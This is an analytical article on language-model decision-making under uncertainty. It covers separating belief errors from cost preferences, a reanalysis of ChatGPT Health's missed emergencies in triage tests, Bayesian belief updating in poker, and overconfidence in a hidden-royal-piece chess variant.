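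Newer models follow stated costs more closely. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three equivalent forms: a probability threshold, a pair of error costs and a bet. A threshold of 20%, for example, is equivalent to a miss costing four times as much as a false alarm, and to a bet that gains four points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three forms. The thresholds for Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B were further off and varied with the form, and models often needed a higher probability before placing a bet. The wording effects in the diagnosis study may therefore be partly a weakness of models from 2025, although the tasks were different.

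### When correct probabilities change the costs

The researchers tested the other repair by adding the reference probability to the decision prompt. They calculated this probability from the expert's network for fever and colic, and estimated it from patient records for heart disease and diabetes. The simulation replaced the model's stated beliefs with these probabilities and kept its fitted costs.

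This time, the simulation was clearly not a usable guide to the repair. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26, so larger predicted gains went with slightly smaller actual ones. The negative sign may not mean much, because the published p-value of 0.01 overstates the evidence. Each model and task contributed several points, one for each set of costs, and those points share the same decisions.

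Yamin and colleagues then fitted new costs to the decisions made with the reference probability in the prompt. When the simulation included both the new probabilities and the new costs, the correlation rose to 0.75. As before, the simulation uses the same decisions it is meant to explain. The result indicates that the prompt had changed the models' apparent preferences, even though it mentioned no costs. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferral had risen.

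A hypothetical patient shows how this can make the prediction fail. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss 2 and a deferral 0.1, both for the user and in the model's baseline decisions. The model then diagnoses the disease when its probability is above 90%, rules it out below 5% and defers in between. It believes that the patient has a 30% chance of disease, but the correct figure is 60%. Correcting the belief should change nothing, because the model would defer at either probability. But suppose that reading the correct figure also raises the model's apparent deferral cost to 0.5. It now diagnoses the disease above 50%, which includes this patient. By the user's costs, the expected loss rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even though the model has a more accurate probability.

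If a model answers that it can't decide when given no probability, but that it can when given one, the probability may have removed a reason for hesitating rather than changed the model's preferences. The logit has no separate term for this, so the effect appears in the deferral cost.

Another of the study's prompts helps to separate these effects by giving the model its own earlier probability instead of the correct one. This also made the models more decisive. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, costs fitted to the new decisions matched all of them, up from 74.6%. A better belief can't explain the change, because the number contained no correction. However, the model may have taken the number for a second opinion, since the prompt said only that the probability "has been estimated", not by whom.

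An engineer could use the model's own probability as a control. If a payment filter makes fewer costly mistakes when given correct probabilities, but improves just as much when given its own, then being given a number explains the improvement. Only the extra improvement from correct probabilities is evidence that the filter's beliefs were at fault.

### Dividing a loss between two faults

Simulations of this kind can also estimate how much of a model's loss comes from wrong beliefs and how much from wrong costs. This requires measuring the loss under each combination of repairs. Here are some invented figures.

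| | Costs uncorrected | Costs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs uncorrected | 100 | 60 |
| Beliefs corrected | 90 | 20 |

Both repairs together remove 80 of the 100 units. The other 20 remain even with correct beliefs and costs, perhaps because some patients' conditions are unpredictable. How to divide the 80 depends on which fault we correct first:

| Order | Credit to beliefs | Credit to costs |
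|---|---|---|
| Beliefs first | 10 | 70 |
| Costs first | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 25 | 55 |

If we correct the beliefs first, the loss falls from 100 to 90, and correcting the costs then reduces it to 20, so wrong beliefs seem to account for only an eighth of the avoidable loss. If we correct the costs first, the loss falls from 100 to 60, and correcting the beliefs then reduces it to 20, so the two faults seem equally serious. Both calculations are correct, so the share of the loss attributed to each fault depends on which we correct first.

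The orders give different results because some errors disappear only after both repairs. For the chest-pain patient, the correct probability is 40% and the correct threshold is 17%. If the chatbot puts the probability at 10% and uses a threshold of 50%, correcting only the probability raises it to 40%, still below the threshold, and correcting only the threshold lowers it to 17%, still above the chatbot's 10%. The patient stays at home in both cases and goes to hospital only after both corrections.

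In the table, correcting beliefs alone gains 10 and correcting costs alone gains 40. The remaining 30 requires correcting both, and it is credited to whichever repair comes second. Averaging each repair's gain over the two orders gives its Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised the rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among a group's members. The rule splits the 30 equally, so beliefs get 10 + 15 = 25 and costs get 40 + 15 = 55. It also works for more faults, but three faults require calculating eight losses and averaging over six orders.

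The equal split is a convention, like those for sharing responsibility among the faults in the Tempe crash. It is useful for comparing models because it gives a single summary that doesn't depend on an arbitrary order of repairs. It is less useful for choosing a repair. An engineer who can make only one repair should compare the separate gains, 10 from correcting the beliefs and 40 from correcting the costs. An engineer who has already corrected the costs should decide whether the remaining gain of 40 justifies correcting the beliefs too. The Shapley share of 25 would understate that gain.

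All of these figures also assume that we can correct one fault without changing the other. A simulation can do that exactly, but the prompts in the diagnosis study could not. The loss of 90 in the table is for a simulated agent with corrected beliefs and unchanged costs. A real model given the correct probabilities might have a much higher or lower loss, because its apparent costs would change too.

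## ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives consumers health guidance, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team of doctors began testing how well it judged the urgency of patients' problems. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that the service under-triaged 52% of clear emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patients needed. Other researchers have since attributed much of this failure to a reluctance to refer patients, or to the multiple-choice format of the test.

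### The 64 emergencies

The doctors wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They varied four details in each of the 60 versions: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This produced 16 variants of each version, or 960 prompts.

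Every prompt required one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently set the correct answers using published guidelines and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They accepted a single answer for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring answers for the rest.

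Only four vignettes had the emergency department as their single correct answer, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' replies in the *Peer Review File* (2026). Two were versions of a worsening asthma attack, and two were versions of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The 64 emergencies are 16 variants of each of these four vignettes. After a reviewer questioned the small number, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies.

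| Condition | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The rate is 52% for the first two conditions and 17% for all six. The later tests took place on 27 January, when OpenAI may already have changed the product, but the headline rate still depends on which conditions the doctors chose. The varied details made little difference to the clear cases, so testing the 16 variants was almost like asking about the same patient 16 times. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT Health misjudged this asthma attack, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle other emergencies.

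### What the errors suggest

The product's written explanations suggest a different fault in each case. In the asthma case, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It may have given the carbon dioxide too little weight, or it may have weighed the evidence correctly but required near-certainty before sending anyone to hospital. In the diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) case, it correctly identified "early or mild DKA" but recommended treatment outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it confused DKA with ordinary high blood sugar, which would be a factual error. These explanations are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer.

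ChatGPT Health also made the opposite mistake. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it told 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as book a doctor's appointment. A general bias against referring patients would not cause this. Underweighting evidence could cause both errors, because it would keep estimates too close to the average patient, making mild cases look more serious and serious cases look milder. The decision rule could also explain both, but only if it was biased against sending people to emergency departments and toward sending them to ordinary doctors.

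ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would not have revealed its errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and even this small difference seems to reflect how difficult the vignettes were. Among answers to the same vignette, confidence did not detectably predict which were correct.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message.

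The objection is fair, because the prompt told the product to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for clarification. But a lack of information doesn't obviously explain the missed emergencies, because the product missed 18 of 32 when the vignette included test results and 15 of 32 without them. That difference could easily be chance.

Health chatbots also often fail to ask necessary questions. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients, found that their main weakness in triage was recommending a level of care without gathering enough clinical information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on safety but passed only 36% of the triage assessments. These results do not measure how often ChatGPT Health asks questions, so OpenAI's objection remains untested.

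### The case for a reluctance to refer

In their reanalysis, Yamin and colleagues asked whether the product failed to recognise emergencies or recognised them but required too high a probability before referring anyone. They could not test the product because the January version was no longer available and OpenAI had not published its instructions. Instead, they used GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind it, and five other models, each at three levels of reasoning. The product's published decisions matched GPT-5-mini's better than any other model's.

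They excluded the 384 prompts for which the physicians would accept either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, leaving the 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department.

The models ranked the patients very well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. ChatGPT Health caught only about 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. With no stated priorities, models from the other families caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

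Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini in the prompt that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. Across all the models, changing the stated ratio moved decisions along most of the ROC curve. They conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral can explain much of the under-triage.

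They repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, adding textbook cases and counting the borderline ones as emergencies. The AUROC was lower, at 0.88 to 0.94. Stating the same costs raised GPT-5-mini's share of emergencies caught by roughly 30%, with slightly more false alarms.

### Problems with that explanation

A high threshold for referral can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors, because its results lay below GPT-5-mini's ROC curve. At the same 10% false-alarm rate, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught well over the 48% of emergencies that ChatGPT Health caught. ChatGPT Health sent about 50 non-emergencies to hospital while advising 33 emergencies to wait. If a high threshold were the only problem, it would have referred the patients it ranked as most urgent first, so it either ranked patients less well than GPT-5-mini or applied its threshold inconsistently.

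Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the product may not have weighed different kinds of errors consistently. The gap was much smaller on the larger set of cases. It also depends on the false-alarm rate of 10%, but Healthcare Brew reports that the product sent no patients without an emergency to the emergency department. Healthcare Brew probably means only patients who could have stayed at home, in which case the false alarms would be patients who needed a doctor within days or weeks.

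GPT-5-mini's response to the stated costs is also hard to explain by a lower threshold alone, because its false alarms didn't increase. Either its ROC curve is vertical at that point, or its earlier decisions lay below the curve and the prompt made its decisions follow its probabilities more closely. The prompt could well have had this effect, because it also included the sentence "You have decision analysis training" and a request for the decision with the lowest expected cost. It may therefore have corrected the model's decision rule as well as the costs the model used.

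GPT-5-mini also showed no reluctance to refer when Yamin and colleagues used its probabilities and decisions to infer how much weight it gave to each kind of error. When no priorities were stated, all 18 combinations of model and reasoning level put moderate to strong weight on safety. If ChatGPT Health was reluctant to refer, the cause may have been something other than the base model's usual priorities, such as OpenAI's instructions.

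Even if ChatGPT Health was cautious about missing emergencies, it could have seemed reluctant to recommend emergency care because it underestimated the risk. Its decisions alone can't distinguish underestimating the probability of an emergency from giving too little weight to missed emergencies relative to false alarms. Underestimation is a realistic possibility because Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

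A high AUROC doesn't rule out a serious error about one condition either. If a model gives all 16 variants of a vignette the same score, its AUROC depends on how it ranks four emergency vignettes against 32 others, only 128 comparisons. Such a model could rank three of the emergencies above everything else and the fourth, an asthma vignette, below six non-emergencies. Its AUROC would be 122/128, or 0.95, but it would miss all 16 variants of the asthma vignette at any threshold that kept the false-alarm rate to 10%.

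The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Yamin and colleagues draw. GPT-5-mini can catch more of these emergencies when a prompt states the costs and asks it to minimise them. This can help in choosing a repair, but it doesn't show that a preference against over-referral caused ChatGPT Health's errors.

### How well models follow stated priorities

Whatever caused the original errors, developers could control a triage system by telling it how bad a needless visit is relative to a missed emergency. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from treating a needless visit as 100 times as bad as a missed emergency to the reverse. They then compared each stated ratio with the one that best explained the model's decisions.

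- GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely when they could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their thresholds when reasoning was off.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

Stating a probability threshold instead of the costs gave similar results. Applying a single threshold to the model's own probabilities generally reproduced 80% to 100% of its decisions.

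Stating the costs doesn't correct a model's probabilities, so Yamin and colleagues also suggest choosing a threshold from cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Suppose that a hospital counts a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm. It tries four thresholds on 200 reviewed cases, 20 of them emergencies, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total loss |
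|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 2 | 57 |
| 17% | 6 | 9 | 39 |
| 8% | 2 | 18 | 28 |
| 3% | 1 | 45 | 50 |

A ratio of 5 implies a threshold of 17% if the model's probabilities are calibrated, but 8% works better here because the model underestimates risk. The hospital could itself apply the 8% threshold to the model's stated probabilities, or it could tell the model to use the equivalent ratio, 0.92/0.08 or 11.5, even though the hospital's real ratio is 5.

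This method works only while the model ranks patients well and its errors stay about the same. The hospital would also need to check the threshold on new cases. Yamin and colleagues chose and scored their best thresholds on the same cases, which makes the results look better than they would be in use. With only four emergency vignettes in the main analysis, one badly ranked vignette could determine the threshold.

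### The answer format

Yamin and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer, while the original test required one of four letters. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the format could change the result. They first wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care.

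| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models usually missed this emergency in one format but not in the other. Both formats contained the same clinical facts, so the models' medical knowledge can't explain the difference.

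The effect reversed when the researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and other details. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as ordinary patient messages, the rate was 21% if the models had to choose a letter and 50% if they answered freely.

But that figure makes the free answers look worse than they were. Every free answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, and the scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". Many of the free answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if a further check gave a worrying result. The researchers used two language models to convert each answer to a letter, so some of the difference comes from the scoring. They accept that their design can't fully separate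 a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the same four prompts. It gave only one response to each, which is too little evidence to say whether it was worse than the other models. The result also shows how much the 52% depends on the other 60 responses, which came from variants of the same vignettes.

### Looking inside smaller models

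When a model gives different answers in different formats, the fault might be in its belief about the patient, if that belief changes with the format, or in the step from belief to action, if the belief stays the same. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, first posted as *Internal representation, not clinical knowledge*) looked inside three small open models for the source of the difference.

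They used the 60 vignettes, rewritten as patient messages, and kept the clinical text identical in both formats. The only change was whether a multiple-choice question followed it. The effect on accuracy depended on the model:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |

Gemma 3 4B often chose "in the next few weeks" when the correct answer was "within 24 to 48 hours". When the researchers reassigned the letters to the four options in every other possible order, its accuracy rose to 69.8%. The original lettering therefore seems to account for most of its disadvantage with multiple choice. The model tended to keep the same advice when the letters changed, so it did not simply prefer one letter.

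The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify the 28 vignettes for which the physicians accepted emergency care. The probes ranked these vignettes above the others almost perfectly when they used activations from the patient's message, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. The AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 for the Gemma models, and to about chance for Qwen, when the activations came from the last position before the answer.

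The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that often respond to a recognisable kind of content. They picked out three medical features in each model, which responded to the patient's message but were inactive just before the model chose a letter. In the Gemma models, features that responded most strongly to the multiple-choice text accounted for over 91% of the direct contributions to the letter choice that the researchers could calculate.

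They conclude that the results favour a fault in converting the clinical information into an answer, but several of the results are weak evidence for this. These models process text from left to right, so a question placed after the patient's message can't affect how they process it. The probes were therefore bound to find almost the same information in the message in both formats. The later fall in the AUROC was also similar in both formats, so it doesn't explain why the answers differed. Qwen still answered 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so it must have used information about urgency that the probe did not find where the AUROC fell.

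The probes may also have scored well without learning a general sign of urgency. The researchers tested them on one vignette at a time after training on the other 59, which included the other version of the same scenario, so a probe could succeed by recognising the scenario. Also, 24 of the 28 "emergencies" were borderline cases for which seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was also acceptable. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models could tell a clear emergency from a borderline one, which is the distinction ChatGPT Health missed.

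The researchers directly tested the suspected features by changing them in Gemma 3 4B, and at most two of the 60 answers changed. The changes to the activations were small, so the features could still matter, but the experiment gives no positive evidence that they cause the errors. None of the three models is the one behind ChatGPT Health.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would need many different emergencies, each paired with a similar case that is less urgent. Testers would ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, and vary the stated costs and the answer format independently. The main explanations predict different results:

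| Fault | Reported probabilities | Effect of a higher stated miss cost | Effect of a new answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to refer | Correct | More emergencies caught, more false alarms | None |
| Risk underestimated in general | Too low, but in the right order | More emergencies caught, more false alarms | None |
| One condition misjudged | Too low for that condition | Misses persist until there are many false alarms | None |
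| Unsuitable answer format | Correct | May reduce misses | Misses largely disappear |

The first two faults differ only in the reported probabilities, so testers would need correct probabilities to compare them with. The physicians' labels are not enough, because they combine the patient's risk with a judgement about how harmful a missed emergency is compared with a needless visit. Testers could use medical records to estimate a more objective quantity, such as the probability that a patient with these symptoms will need life-saving treatment within a day.

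The prompts would also have to differ only in the cost ratio. Comparing a ratio of 5 with a ratio of 1 would then isolate the effect of the costs, because both prompts would remind the model to minimise expected cost. Another set of conversations could test OpenAI's objection by letting the model ask questions, with answers taken from a fixed patient record.

Outside researchers could do all of this with GPT-5-mini, but only OpenAI could run the January version of the product with and without its hidden instructions. If the product referred more patients at the same reported probabilities without them, the instructions had probably raised its threshold for referral. If the product still missed the asthma attack and gave it a low probability, OpenAI would need to improve how the product assesses asthma.

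## Poker and hidden-piece chess: beliefs checked against a known answer

Nobody could say what probability of an emergency ChatGPT Health should have assigned to each vignette. Games with hidden information let testers check beliefs against a known answer. In poker, testers who know how the opponent bets can calculate the correct probability of each hand the opponent might hold, so they can check a single belief. In a computer game with a secret, testers can compare the player's beliefs with the secret recorded by the software, but they need many turns to check calibration.

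In both cases, testers can score a belief without looking at the move that followed, which is useful because a model can make a good move while holding a wrong belief. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or defect. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time but made the best move 87% of the time. Defecting was the best reply, and the model tended to defect when it was unsure.

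*Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 2013) describes a poker program in which one part estimates the chance of winning from the cards and the opponent's behaviour, and a separate set of betting curves turns that chance into a bet. A language model has no such division, so researchers have to prompt it to state its beliefs.

### A language model's beliefs in poker

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, in two-player poker. They compared the beliefs with two reference probabilities. The card-only reference comes from counting the hands the opponent could hold. The strategy-aware reference starts from that count and applies Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions.

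The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only reference by a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017). This distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and usually runs from 0 to 1. The difference is very small, about the distance between probabilities of 50% and 52%. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the betting, or that its beliefs were close to either reference.

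The model's beliefs about weak hands were far off. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the reference was 66%. If hands are divided only into trash and everything else, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions is 0.43.

Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect, but overreaction to evidence could also produce the 17% estimate. A player who knew that 66% of hands were trash would reach 17% by treating a worthless signal as about 9.5 times as likely with a better hand as with a trash hand, because that would divide the odds of trash by 9.5.

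The model's updates were 3 to 6 times too large and correlated at only about 0.06 with the updates Bayes' rule required. The model seems to have changed its beliefs by a similar amount however strong the evidence was. If "too large" describes the spread of the updates, a regression of the actual updates on the correct ones would have a slope of 0.06 × 3 to 0.06 × 6, or about 0.2 to 0.4. Someone who saw only that slope would conclude that the model reacted too little, although its typical update was far too large.

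These comparisons also depend on what the researchers assume about the opponent. Suppose the opponent has a 20% chance of a strong hand and raises with 80% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones. A raise then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the correct belief is 50%. If the opponent bluffs more, raising with 40% of weak hands, the ratio is 2 and the correct belief is 33%. A player who answers 33% underreacts to the first opponent but is right about the second. The card-only reference avoids this problem because it needs no assumption about betting.

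A model's stated beliefs may also be less accurate than the information in its activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and two other open models in three games, including a simplified three-player poker with 20 numbered cards. They trained probes on the models' activations just before each move and also asked the models directly for their beliefs. The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five tasks, including guessing an opponent's card.

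Sobotka and colleagues calculate that acting optimally on the beliefs decoded by the probes would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. They conclude that the models struggle to turn beliefs into actions. But researchers train a probe on the true answers, so it can pick up information that the model never uses. A model that fails to use information has a different fault from one that reaches a conclusion and then ignores it. Pushing the models' activations towards a particular belief changed their actions only weakly, which is consistent with the models not using that information. Writing the beliefs into the prompt changed the actions more, but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

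### Estimating the two weights from four hands

Grether's regression, which gives the prior and the evidence separate weights in Bayes' rule, can separate base-rate neglect from underweighted evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. Testers need hands in which the prior and the evidence vary independently, as in these four invented ones. The last three columns show the probability of a strong hand that three faulty players would state, where a and b are the weights on the prior and the evidence.

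| Hand | Prior odds of a strong hand | Likelihood ratio of the bet | Correct belief | Neglects the prior (a = 0.5, b = 1) | Underweights evidence (a = 1, b = 0.5) | Does both (a = b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 50% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 16 | 80% | 89% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 to 16 | 4 | 20% | 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 to 16 | 16 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

We can recover the weights of the player who neglects the prior by comparing pairs of hands. Hands 1 and 3 have the same evidence, but their prior odds differ by a factor of 4. The player states 67% and 50%, which are odds of 2 and 1 and differ by a factor of only 2. The weight on the prior is therefore log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. Hands 1 and 2 have the same prior, but their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of 4. The player's odds also rise by a factor of 4, from 2 to 8, so the weight on the evidence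 is 1.

Real answers are noisy, so different pairs would give slightly different weights. The regression finds the weights that best fit all the hands, along with a constant for any consistent bias towards one answer.

Testers can also estimate one weight at a time. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a medical-style test that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The paper changes only the base rate, from 1% to 10% to 30%, so the correct probabilities after a positive result are 8%, 50% and 79%. Regressing the log odds of the model's answers on the log odds of the base rate gives a slope equal to the model's weight on the prior, which should be 1. The intercept also matters, because a model with a slope of 1 could still state probabilities that are always too high.

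### When the weights cannot be separated

The player who makes both errors gets hands 1 and 4 exactly right, because the evidence in those hands cancels the prior and any player who weights the two equally says 50%. Testers who used only these two hands could estimate the difference between the weights but not either weight. The same problem arises whenever the log prior odds and the log likelihood ratio stay in a fixed proportion from hand to hand.

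A second problem arises if every hand has the same prior, which can easily happen in poker because all hands come from the same deck. Neglecting that prior then shifts every answer by the same amount, which looks just like a steady lean towards one answer.

Any disagreement between the testers and the player about how the opponent bets also affects the estimated evidence weight. Suppose the testers think that a small raise has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a large raise 16, but the player thinks the opponent bluffs more and puts them at 2 and 4. The regression gives the player an evidence weight of 0.5, even if the player applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Telling the player how the opponent bets would correct this error, but it wouldn't help a player who already knew the likelihood ratios and underweighted them.

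If testers use the player's own stated prior instead of a known one, random error in the stated prior pulls its estimated weight towards zero, so a player who weighed the prior correctly could seem to neglect it. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* deals with this by using the actual prior as an instrument, so the estimate relies only on the variation in stated priors that the actual priors predict.

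Extreme answers can make the regression impossible. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and Claude and calculated likelihood ratios from their answers. In one part of the experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. A ratio is infinite when a model assigns the evidence zero probability if the claim is false, and the regression can't use such a ratio because its logarithm is also infinite.

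### Whether newer models make smaller errors

Recent models make few mistakes in combining evidence when a task gives them all the numbers. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models the contents of several urns, the prior probability of each urn, the colour of a chip drawn in public and a report from another observer. In nine of ten configurations, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. This fits the earlier trend in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, where consistency with Bayes' rule correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size.

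Models do less well when they have to judge the strength of the evidence themselves. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant after hearing from the prosecution or the defence. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct ones, and small models' beliefs correlated more weakly. All the models deviated from Bayes' rule, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

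Some reasoning models overreact to new evidence, which is the opposite of conservatism. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for the best biochemical candidate over several rounds, and they seem to have discarded most of their prior belief after the first round of data. The researchers couldn't calculate a correct posterior, so they checked whether the models' beliefs moved too much. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the sum of squared changes in belief should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p × (1 − p). A belief that goes from 20% to 70% and back has a total squared change of 0.5, but its uncertainty hasn't fallen. Anyone's beliefs can occasionally move like this, but doing so regularly is a sign of overreaction. The test depends on accurate estimates of the models' beliefs,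 and some of these came from another language model that read the reasoning and estimated what the first model believed.

These studies used different tasks and measures, and none estimated both weights for older and newer models on the same cases. We therefore can't tell how quickly the errors are shrinking, or whether a model that combines given numbers perfectly would also weigh a poker bet correctly.

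### Chess with a hidden royal piece

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant called Regent Chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, which is the king at the start. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly make any of their own pieces the Regent, and can do so again after 15 more moves. The software records which piece is the Regent.

On each turn, the model gave its move and its beliefs in a single response. It listed the squares where it thought the opponent's Regent might be, with a probability for each, and assigned the remaining probability to all the other pieces. Over 80 games against a simple chess program, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares it had given a probability of at least 50%. Only one of the 62 captured pieces was the Regent.

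Other models did better, but the samples were very small. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24 with a short output limit and 4 of 10 with a longer one.

The model's false beliefs did not cause most of its captures, which it probably made for ordinary chess reasons. In 91 captures, it had named at least two possible squares for the Regent, but it captured on one of them only 24 times, about as often as chance would predict. In one game, it gave a 70% chance that the Regent was on one square and a 20% chance that it was on another, then captured a piece on a third square and won because that piece was the Regent. Someone who looked only at the result would have counted this as a success.

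### Whether selecting captures biases the result

Turns with captures are an unusual sample. The opponent tends to put its Regent on a safe square and moves the royal status to another piece if the Regent comes under attack, so a piece the model can capture is less likely to be the Regent. Joshi acknowledges this bias.

A model could therefore have a low success rate at captures even if its beliefs were calibrated overall. Suppose that on each of 100 turns a model gives some square a 60% chance of holding the Regent, and it is right on 60 of them. Because the opponent protects the Regent, the model can capture the piece on that square on only 5 of the 60 turns when it is right, but on 20 of the 40 turns when it is wrong. If it captures whenever it can, only 5 of its 25 captures (20%) take the Regent.

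However, the model can see whether a piece is open to capture before it states a probability. A player who used that evidence would have said 20% on those 25 turns and 73% on the other 75. Selection can therefore explain a low success rate only if the model failed to use evidence on the board, which is itself an error in its belief. An engineer who plans to let a system act alone whenever its confidence is above 50% also needs to know the success rate at the moment of capture.

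Another imbalance arises because a correct capture ends the game, while a wrong one lets it continue. Each game can therefore contribute at most one correct capture, but a game in which the model is badly confused can contribute many wrong ones.

Joshi avoided both problems by also scoring every square the model named on every turn, except in the opening, when the Regent must still be the king. He compared the model with a uniform guess, which gives each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability. The model's mean squared error was higher than the uniform guess's by 0.059 in one batch of games and 0.070 in another. No tracking program Joshi tested reliably beat the uniform guess either, because the opponent moved its royal status at nearly random times. The model therefore couldn't be expected to find the Regent, but it should have been much less confident.

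Another benchmark had already ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of 15 models, so it may be overconfident about everything. Joshi doubts this because about 99% of the excess error at captures came from high-confidence captures. But a generally overconfident model would also have most of its error in its most confident answers, because under squared error an 80% belief in something false adds 0.64 to the total and a 10% belief adds only 0.01.

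### Newer models in the same game

Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, repeated the experiment with more games and newer models. These are the captures made at a stated probability of at least 50%, with two output limits combined:

| Model | Confident captures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 235 | 20 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 202 | 122 (60%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84 | 59 (70%) |

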